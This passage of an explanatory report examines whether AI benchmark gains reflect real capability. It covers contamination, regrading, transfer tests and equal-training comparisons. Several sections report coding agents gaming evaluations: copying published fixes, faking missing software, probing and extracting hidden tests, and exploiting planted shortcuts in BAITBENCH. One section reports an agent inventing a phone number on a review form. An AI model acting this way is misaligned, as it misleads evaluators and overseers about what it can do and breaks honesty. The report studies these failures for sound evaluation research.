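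The drops were larger on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain also had an AI auditor read Opus 4.8's 731 attempts without knowing which had passed. The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

Counting copied answers overstates how much a score is inflated, because agents often copy answers they could have worked out themselves. Opus 4.8's successes with a retrieved fix make up about 55% of all the tasks (0.63 × 87.1), yet closing off access lowered its score by only 14.1 points. If it kept every success it had earned without copying, it must also have solved about three quarters of the tasks where it had copied. Similarly, Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied the published solution in 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them (68%) after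 the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts most of this software.

Cursor sells a competing model and promotes its own private benchmark, so it isn't a neutral source. However, its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues' figures show an effect in the same direction. The effect may be larger or smaller in other set-ups. Cursor used copies of the tasks from before a repair that removed later fixes from the software's history, and Jain notes that models tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping.

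Other benchmarks and companies have had the same problem. The AI company Poolside found that all four of the agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to this sort of lookup. It repaired the tasks and, according to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), found no significant reward hacking in its own models' runs. The Decoder describes a worse case, in which IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, briefly seemed to beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment had contained the later fixes, and the model had read them.

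Looking up a fix is sometimes the right thing to do, such as when a programmer finds a published solution to a client's bug. But people mostly want coding agents for problems that nobody has solved yet, where there is no published fix to find. Even when access is restricted, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have memorised the fix in training. Some of the 73.0% could therefore still come from memorised fixes, and only new tasks would reveal this.

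### Regrading the same answers

A change in the scorer can change a model's grade even when its answers stay the same. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the grading software sometimes couldn't install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests needed to replace. A correct solution then failed. This happened in 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and in none after Dan and colleagues repaired the software.

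The old scorer also passed work that should have failed. It ran in the same workspace the agent had used, so anything the agent had tampered with there could affect the grade. Some agents that couldn't download software they needed made a fake version. Their solutions passed in that workspace, then failed when the researchers moved only the submitted changes to a clean copy and graded them again.

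Dan and colleagues also removed 89 tasks and rewrote many instructions that had left out something the hidden tests required. For one task, the tests expected an app's name without its file extension, but the instructions didn't say so. No system had solved the task, but all five solved it after the correction. These edits change the tasks as well as the scoring, so a higher score on the new version than on the old one doesn't show that a system has improved.

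### Three time horizons for one model

Deciding how to count cheating can matter far more than any of these repairs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three estimates:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
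|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

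An invented example shows how the three estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes 15 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails in 4 and cheats in 5. Its success rate is 40% (6/15) if cheating counts as failure, 73% (11/15) if it counts as success, and 60% (6/10) if the evaluators exclude the attempts with cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so counting cheating as failure puts it below 16 hours, and the other two methods put it above. METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of these scoring decisions can change the estimate a lot.

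METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, though it may never have tried to do it honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts may also be a biased sample, since a model may cheat more on tasks it finds hard.

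The 11.3 hours is not a safe lower limit either, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. By its standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, but the uncertainty is too large to say the two are equally capable. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this review changed none of its conclusions.

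Finding an exploit takes some ability. In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and couldn't, because the test machine had a newer version of the program. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. The same skill might help in finding security flaws, but the benchmark was supposed to measure how well the agent repairs programs. If the next model is better at finding exploits, its score will rise even if it repairs programs no better than before. Evaluators who care about both skills need to score them separately.

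### Planting a shortcut on purpose

METR had to look for cheating after the fact, without knowing what form it would take. *BAITBENCH*, from August 2026, makes cheating easier to detect by planting a known shortcut in each task. An agent is given a table of data and must write a program that predicts one column from the others. It can check its program against a public test set any number of times. The researchers then test the program on a hidden set where the shortcut doesn't work, so a large gap between the two scores suggests that the agent used the shortcut.

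The benchmark has three kinds of task. In the first, rows come in groups, as if the same household appeared many times in a table of electricity use. The value to predict is

*y* = (a part that depends on the measurements) + (a fixed amount for the group) + noise

A program that solves the task as intended learns the first part. But every group in the public test set also appears in the training data, so a program can look up the group's past values and get the fixed amount too. The hidden set contains only new groups. In the second kind of task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows, with the same answers.

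In the third kind, the answers are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% except by luck. An agent can still get a high public score by trying many programs and keeping the best, much as a company can by testing many variants on a leaderboard. In the smallest version, which has 20 public test rows, a random guesser's score has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the best of 50 independent guessers would score about 75% on average. In the largest version, which has 20,000 rows, the best of 50 would average less than 51%.

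Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks. AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is misleading because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%. The rates also depended heavily on the task, at 82.5% for the grouped rows, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a different harness made no significant difference.

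In half of the runs, the instructions were only to get the best public score. It seems harsh to call an agent a cheat for using group labels it was given, and in real work the same households might well appear again. The other half are a better test of cheating, because their instructions included a warning against leaks and duplicates. With that warning, the overall rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. It fell from 62.2% to 37.8% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 51.1% to 59.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent's intentions don't matter, though, for judging whether a score reflects skill. On the prediction tasks with a real pattern, the program did worse on the hidden set in every run that the judges called reward hacking.

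The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so that agreement doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A hidden test set can still expose a false gain when nobody knows how the agent got it, as long as the trick doesn't also work on the hidden data. This gives it an advantage over monitoring for particular kinds of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds forbidden files to 89 command-line tasks and records whether an agent opens them. Every recorded case is real, but the benchmark misses agents that cheat in other ways, so it gives only a lower bound on the rate of cheating.

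## Testing whether gains carry over to other tasks

New questions, altered questions and a different harness mostly leave the task itself the same. A model could pass all of those tests and still be good only at that kind of task, as SF was with digits but not with consonants. Transfer tests can reveal this, and they form a ladder, with each rung further from the original benchmark:

| Rung | What changes | Example for a model that has improved at fixing bugs |
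|---|---|---|
| Unseen items of the same benchmark | Only the items | Other bugs from the same benchmark |
| A related benchmark | The items, their source and often the format | Bugs from a different benchmark |
| A different task in the same field | What the model has to do | Finishing a half-written function |
| Real work | The setting, the goal and the judge | A fix that the people who run a project accept |

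A gain on a higher rung is better evidence of capability. The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because the new task may be too hard to show a difference, have too few items, or require a format the model handles badly. Which rung evaluators need to test depends on the claim. Claiming that a model fixes more bugs requires a gain on the second rung, while claiming that it is better at programming requires a gain on at least the third.

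### Finding duplicates that share no wording

The soft contamination study by Spiesberger and colleagues covers the two lowest rungs. To find duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*| |*b*|)

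which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The researchers processed all of the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in all.

Two problems can be very similar without being duplicates. For example, two exercises about lists may need different methods. So for each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of each training dataset and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs Gemini had flagged. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 60–85% were duplicates.

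The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge caught at least 96% of the pairs that people considered exact or equivalent, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem only partly covered the other. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because of the missed pairs, but this is too confident for their finding that 76% of CodeForces problems have a duplicate. When a judge checks 100 candidates for each problem, a false-alarm rate of only 1.4% would give 76% of problems at least one "duplicate" even if none existed. The second check should have removed many false alarms, but the hand-labelled sample is too small to show that the rate fell even to 1.4%. If only the most similar candidate for each problem is counted, 28.4% of CodeForces problems have a duplicate.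 This figure is more reliable because each problem has only one chance of a false alarm.

### Training on half a benchmark

The researchers split three benchmarks in half to test how training on duplicates affects scores. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items) and tested it on the original items from both halves. The duplicates were exact copies in some runs and rewritten versions in others, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for both.

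One of the benchmarks was MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The others were ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and MBPP's Python exercises. Each had a related benchmark as a control: TrueDetective (more mysteries) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (short Python functions) for MBPP. These are the changes from the model's score before this training, in points:

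| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, most heavily rewritten | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, rewritten | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The most striking result is on MuSR, where the model improved as much on stories it had never seen as on those it had trained on, but got no better at TrueDetective's mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to describe gains that carry over to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

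The unseen half of MuSR works like a fresh-item test. An evaluator who compared the model's scores on the two halves would find no drop and correctly conclude that the model hadn't memorised anything. But the model's score would still have risen from 66% to about 87% through practice on this one kind of story. Similarly, the stable scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on GSM1k make it unlikely that these models relied on memorised GSM8K answers, but don't rule out heavy practice on school mathematics problems.

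A fresh-item test would have worked better for the model trained on exact copies of MBPP exercises, which gained 16.6 points on the half it had seen and only 2.4 on the other half. When the training used rewritten exercises instead, the two gains were nearly equal, so a fresh-item test would have missed most of the effect.

### How good were the related benchmarks?

The evidence that the gains stayed inside the benchmark is weaker than the evidence that they reached unseen items. Before training, Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so these mysteries could still be too hard for a model that had become noticeably better at solving mysteries. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which are a poor test of whether a model has improved at logic puzzles. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that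 benchmark, so many of the "unseen" items weren't new to it.

Of the three, HumanEval is the most similar to MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions, and it is the only one whose score changed. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The rise is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so chance may account for some of it. In an earlier version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) suggested that their rewritten exercises were varied enough to force the model to learn something more general.

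That is plausible, because exact copies of the same exercises did not help on HumanEval. But only one control was both closely related and not too hard for the model, and it was the only one that showed clear transfer. With better controls, MuSR and ZebraLogic might have shown some transfer too. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that flat scores on their controls are only weak evidence, and they recommend pairing each benchmark with a related one on which the model already scores well above chance.

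The researchers also trained on the items most similar to each benchmark that were not duplicates. This had little effect on MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score from 36.9% to 22.9%, so they conclude that a similar topic isn't enough to raise scores. But for MuSR, even the most similar items did not resemble its stories. For MBPP, the similar items raised the score by 2.4 points, while the rewritten duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points. The difference between these two gains is only about one standard error.

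### A more realistic dose

A developer is unlikely to train a model only on copies of a benchmark. To estimate a realistic rate of duplication, the researchers examined the 0.1% of training data most similar to MBPP items and found that about 40% of these matches were duplicates. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.4 gives 0.0004, or four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

They then took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR stories, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with a copy that had trained only on clean examples:

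| Model | Extra gain on seen items (points) | Extra gain on unseen items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The earlier version's abstract reported gains of 13–19 points on unseen items, but its main text reported 10–11 points, as the current version does.

The Olmo result is the least certain. Halfway through training, the contaminated and clean models did equally well on unseen items, and part of the later gap came from the clean model dropping from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated model finished about 5 points above the clean model's halfway score. The two Qwen models provide better evidence because their clean copies also improved but still finished about 10 points behind the contaminated ones.

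This dose is realistic for MBPP, whose stock exercises are common on the web, but the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Because they duplicated all 125 seen items at once, one training example in 20 was a MuSR story. The experiment shows that a modest amount of benchmark-like material can raise scores on unseen items by about 10 points, but not that this has happened to any published MuSR score.

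Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more basic objection. Developers may not need models that generalise far if they can train them on every common kind of task. A model with thousands of narrow skills could be very useful, and its gain on each benchmark would be a real gain in one of those skills. But a high score would then be evidence only about tasks like those in training, and developers should say so.

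### Do gains in fixing bugs help with other programming?

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests the third rung, a different task in the same field. It starts with seven public models that other teams had trained to fix bugs as agents, mainly to do well on SWE-bench. All seven score far higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they were built from. In that benchmark, 46% of the tasks come from Django, a Python framework for building websites.

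The researchers made three new tasks from Django's code. In generation, a model writes a function from its description. In completion, it finishes a half-written function. In repair, it fixes a damaged function, given the file and the resulting error report. Django's own test suite checks the answers. If the training had improved the models' general ability to work with this kind of code, their scores on these tasks should have risen too. The researchers also used recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

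These are the changes from each original model, in points:

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
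| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores rose in 10 cases and fell in 18. Two models, OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the new tasks, which explains some of the largest drops. Excluding these two models, scores rose in 9 cases and fell in 11. Each model attempted each of the 359 Django items only once, so a change of a few points could easily be due to chance. The training seems to have done little for other programming tasks, but there is no good evidence that it generally made the models worse at them.

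Even repair, which sounds closest to SWE-bench, improved in only one model. This may be because the test conditions differed so much. On SWE-bench, an agent explores a project with tools over many steps, while in the Django tasks the model gets one file and answers once. The original 32-billion-parameter model behind the first four rows scored only 7% on SWE-bench but 47% on repair. It could apparently correct a good deal of code already, and the training may mainly have taught it to navigate a project and use an agent's tools. Those skills are useful in an agent, but a higher SWE-bench score that comes from them doesn't show that the model writes better code.

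Shibaev and colleagues next trained models on each Django task separately. All three tasks use the same code and none uses tools, so test conditions are less likely to explain a failure to transfer. All six trained models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other two tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. For example, after training on repair, the smaller model improved from 17.8% to 41.0% on repair but gained only 0.3 points on completion.

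The study used small training sets (3,180 examples) and one training recipe on fairly old open models. Developers of leading models train on many kinds of task at once, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that gains across a broad range of benchmarks are better evidence of general improvement. Their study is a good reason to doubt claims of better "coding ability" that rest on SWE-bench alone, especially for a small model trained to do well on it.

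Gains may fail to carry over because models trained on narrow data learn narrow skills. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmark Shadows* that training data aligned with benchmarks raises particular scores while limiting broader learning. In controlled experiments, they trained a small model on less varied data, for instance by repeating a random tenth of the examples ten times. But random repetition doesn't favour any benchmark, so the experiments are a better test of the effects of less varied data than of training for a benchmark.

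### Separating shared ability from the rest of a score

Evaluators can also look for transfer in existing scores. A real capability gain should raise a model's scores on many benchmarks, while a shortcut should raise only one or a few. Statistical models formalise this by estimating an ability that all the benchmarks share.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use one of the simplest versions. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

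score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit the 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Suppose a model's results on other benchmarks put its ability at 2.0. On a new benchmark with difficulty 1.5 and slope 2, the formula predicts σ(1), or 73%. If the model actually scores 85%, the extra 12 points are specific to that benchmark. They could come from a shortcut or from a real strength in that area. Ho and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Anthropic may simply have put more effort into programming than into images.

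The formula also implies that a flat score on a very hard benchmark is weak evidence that a model hasn't improved. With a slope of 1, raising a model's ability by 0.55 lifts its score from 50% to 63% if its ability starts equal to the benchmark's difficulty. If its ability starts 4 units below, the same improvement lifts the score only from 1.8% to 3.1%. Points gained on different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, and a transfer test can miss a real gain if its benchmark is too hard.

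### Shared ability or model size?

A shared ability estimated this way may largely reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns adjusted for each model's parameter count, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

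He first used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human abilities. In its simplest form, it assumes that

score on task *t* = (weight of task *t*) × (shared factor) + (part specific to task *t*)

The full method allows several shared factors, and Kearns used five. One of them accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, even though size was not an input to the analysis. Bigger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a method for finding what raises all the scores together will tend to pick up size.

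Kearns proposes an alternative in which size influences abilities, which in turn influence scores. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' formula. In this version, the dominant factor disappeared, and two large factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Kearns takes this as a sign that the single general factor was illusory.

However, the general factor seems to have broken up because he transformed the scores, not because the analysis took size into account. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same split as when he included it. The alternative model predicted scores on held-out tasks better on average, but the improvement was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

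A shared ability can be real even if it correlates with model size, since larger models may do better on these tasks because they are more capable. But a rise in the shared factor doesn't establish that a particular gain is real, because greater size can raise the factor while something else, such as contamination, raises the model's score on one benchmark. Comparing models of similar size helps reduce this problem.

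A shared factor can also include shared shortcuts. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks in this study are all multiple-choice, so a model that became better at handling that format could improve on many of them at once. To rule this out, researchers need benchmarks that differ in format as well as subject.

### A check on publicised benchmarks

If AI companies train for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing 9 benchmarks that at least one leading company had reported with 10 that none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

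The researchers estimated each model's ability separately from each group of benchmarks. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the analysis with different anchors. On average, estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. Leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress (the paper reports a sixth of a year, but these figures give about a fifth).

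The researchers tested whether chance could explain the gap by repeatedly splitting the benchmarks into two random groups and measuring the difference. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor. Random groups often produced a gap as large as the real one, so there was no statistically significant sign of inflation.

With so few benchmarks, though, the test could have detected only a fairly large effect. If the differences between random groups follow a normal distribution, the average p-value implies that a gap would have needed to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach significance, depending on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. The true gap would have had to be about six to eight months for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These estimates are rough, but the test could easily have missed inflation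 worth a few months of progress.

The formula can also hide inflation completely. Suppose that training for a publicised benchmark adds the same amount *d* to every model's apparent ability on it. The score then depends on

(C_m + *d*) − D_b = C_m − (D_b − *d*)

so the fitted values can treat the benchmark as easier by *d* and leave the models' abilities unchanged. The method can detect inflation only if some models benefit more than others. It could also miss inflation that spreads, since practice for a publicised programming benchmark might raise scores on a similar one that no company reports.

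The result is therefore some evidence against a large, uneven advantage on publicised benchmarks as a group. It doesn't rule out inflated scores for a particular company or benchmark, because one badly inflated score would have little effect on an average over many models.

### From benchmark tests to real work

Even a gain that appears across many benchmarks may not carry over to real work. Software benchmarks grade code with hidden tests, but project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and avoids problems the tests don't check for. Kapoor and colleagues mention having maintainers audit SWE-bench solutions as one way to make these scores more meaningful.

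An invented example shows how much such an audit could change the picture:

| | Passes the tests | Accepted, of those that pass | Passes and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| New model | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The benchmark score rises by 20 points, but the share of tasks that end in usable code rises by only 5 points. A fair audit would also have the maintainers judge fixes written by people, without telling them which fixes those are. Maintainers reject some human work too, so an acceptance rate of 50% is hard to interpret without that comparison.

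A more direct approach is to give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting and study closely what it does. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides programming, the task included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

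The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some login details were stored. The task cost about $1,000, but writing the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form. An automatic test of the app's code would not have revealed the waste, the invented number, or the agent's ability to handle the paperwork.

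Real tasks can also show that benchmarks underestimate what agents can do. An agent may fail a benchmark item because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, or because the evaluators can't afford to let it work for long. One experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on each of hundreds of benchmark items. The survey by Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents are far better at long programming tasks than at operating a computer visually, so success in one kind of work doesn't guarantee success in another.

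A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time can still succeed on its first attempt. Measuring a gain requires several attempts by both an old and a new model, with the same budget and the same rules for human help. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their open-world tests can vary more between runs than between agents.

Real work can also have shortcuts. Because the web changes between tests, a later agent may find a description of how an earlier one completed the same task. To learn whether the next model is better at publishing apps, evaluators should ask both it and the earlier model for a new app, and check whether either has looked up the old one.

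## Comparing models after equal preparation

Evaluators can use new items, altered questions and transfer tests to detect whether a model has practised for a benchmark. They can also make the practice equal by training every model on the same examples of a task before testing them on the benchmark. A model that has already practised should gain little from this training, while one that hasn't should catch up. If a new model leads an old one by 60% to 40% before this training and by 66% to 62% after it, most of the 20-point lead came from something the old model could learn from the examples.

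### Newer and older models at equal compute

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned into chat assistants. They separated models from before November 2023 from later ones, because around then developers began reporting that they prepared models for benchmark-like tasks during pretraining. Some developers added questions with answers to the pretraining data. Others used benchmark scores to choose between data mixtures.

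*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate version. The researchers score pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and by default keep only the best-scoring 10% of the text. Such data could give a model a lot of relevant training without including any benchmark items.

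More pretraining usually raises scores whatever a model's age, so a fair comparison has to allow for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining took. A common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Llama 2 70B has 70 billion and trained on 2 trillion. By this formula they took similar amounts of compute, about 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations.

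The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

- *A* is a model's accuracy on the benchmark, from 0 to 1.
- *C* is its pretraining compute.
- *c*ₑ is the point on the logarithmic scale where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is the steepness of the rise after that point.
- *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
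- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- *r* is the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.25 with four options.

The full equation also has a term for random error. For example, if α is 0.15 per tenfold increase in compute and scores start to rise at 10²² operations, an older model with 10²³ operations should score 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 on a four-option test. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 0.473.

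Newer models initially led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU (θ = 0.073) and 19 points on GSM8K (θ = 0.191). The researchers then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and retested them on MMLU. For GSM8K, they trained the models on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting them. The older models improved far more, and both leads shrank to about half a point. Neither remaining lead was statistically significant.

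In a longer version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) estimated the remaining lead with a slightly different equation. Their standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +1 points on MMLU and −6 to +6 on GSM8K, so the MMLU estimate is much more precise.

The comparison also measures progress per unit of training compute, so a newer model can still beat an older one by using more compute. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and takes much less compute to run, because it is roughly a ninth of the size. The equation shows no progress here, because the two models took similar amounts of compute to train.

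### Does the same training make models equal?

Models that had practised before the study still had more total practice after it. The method therefore works only if practice eventually stops helping, so that models reach the same level with or without earlier practice. The older models did catch up, which suggests that the training was long enough.

Training made several newer models worse at first, so the researchers retrained them with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller. To check whether a poor learning rate had held the newer models back, they tried five rates on each and kept the best, while leaving the older models as they were. This only moved the newer models from 0.5 points behind the older ones on MMLU to 0.5 points ahead.

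If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving some older models the same practice should produce a similar lead over the rest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. They then trained both groups further. These are the gaps in points:

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap at first | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
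| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | under 1 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | under 1 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | under 1 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | under 1 |

The practised copies had a slightly bigger lead than the newer models did, which makes sense because some of the newer models may not have practised.

So practice is enough to create a gap this large, and equal training can remove an advantage that we know came from practice. This doesn't prove that practice created the original gap, since better general pretraining data might have had the same effect.

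### The same questions in another format

Changing the question format provides better evidence. An MMLU prompt lists four options, and the model picks one. ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) also have four options, but the prompt usually doesn't list them. In this format, called cloze evaluation, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

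Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models in both formats and found these gaps between newer and older models, in points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | under 1 |

The questions and the models are the same in both formats. If the newer models had memorised the answers or knew more science, they should have led in both. They led only when they had to choose an answer from a list, so their lead came mainly from familiarity with the format. MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, but newer models seem to have scored higher on it mostly because they were better at multiple-choice questions.

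Cloze evaluation is fairly imprecise. A model can assign a low probability to a correct option just because of its wording, so the scores could fail to show a small difference in knowledge. But cloze scores rise smoothly with compute, so the format does detect differences between models, and it would be surprising if it missed a 12-point advantage.

### Did the newer models know more mathematics?

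There is no such check for GSM8K, which has no answer options. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems also teaches much more than a format.

Two students might take a French exam, one after a year of lessons and the other after none. If they then take the same long course and get equal marks, we can conclude that the first student has no special talent for French, but she did know more French before the course. Similarly, the newer models may really have been better at school mathematics because they had practised it. Equal training suggests that their lead came from practice, but fresh items and transfer tests are needed to show whether the skill they had gained was narrow or broad.

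On harder benchmarks, equal training didn't always close the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the trained models on five more benchmarks without adapting the training data. The newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR. Practice had also greatly improved scores on MuSR's story puzzles in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments on soft contamination. A leaderboard's organisers had chosen GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought contamination unlikely, so leaked items probably don't explain the newer models' original lead on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, the lead shrank by 40% and was no longer significant.

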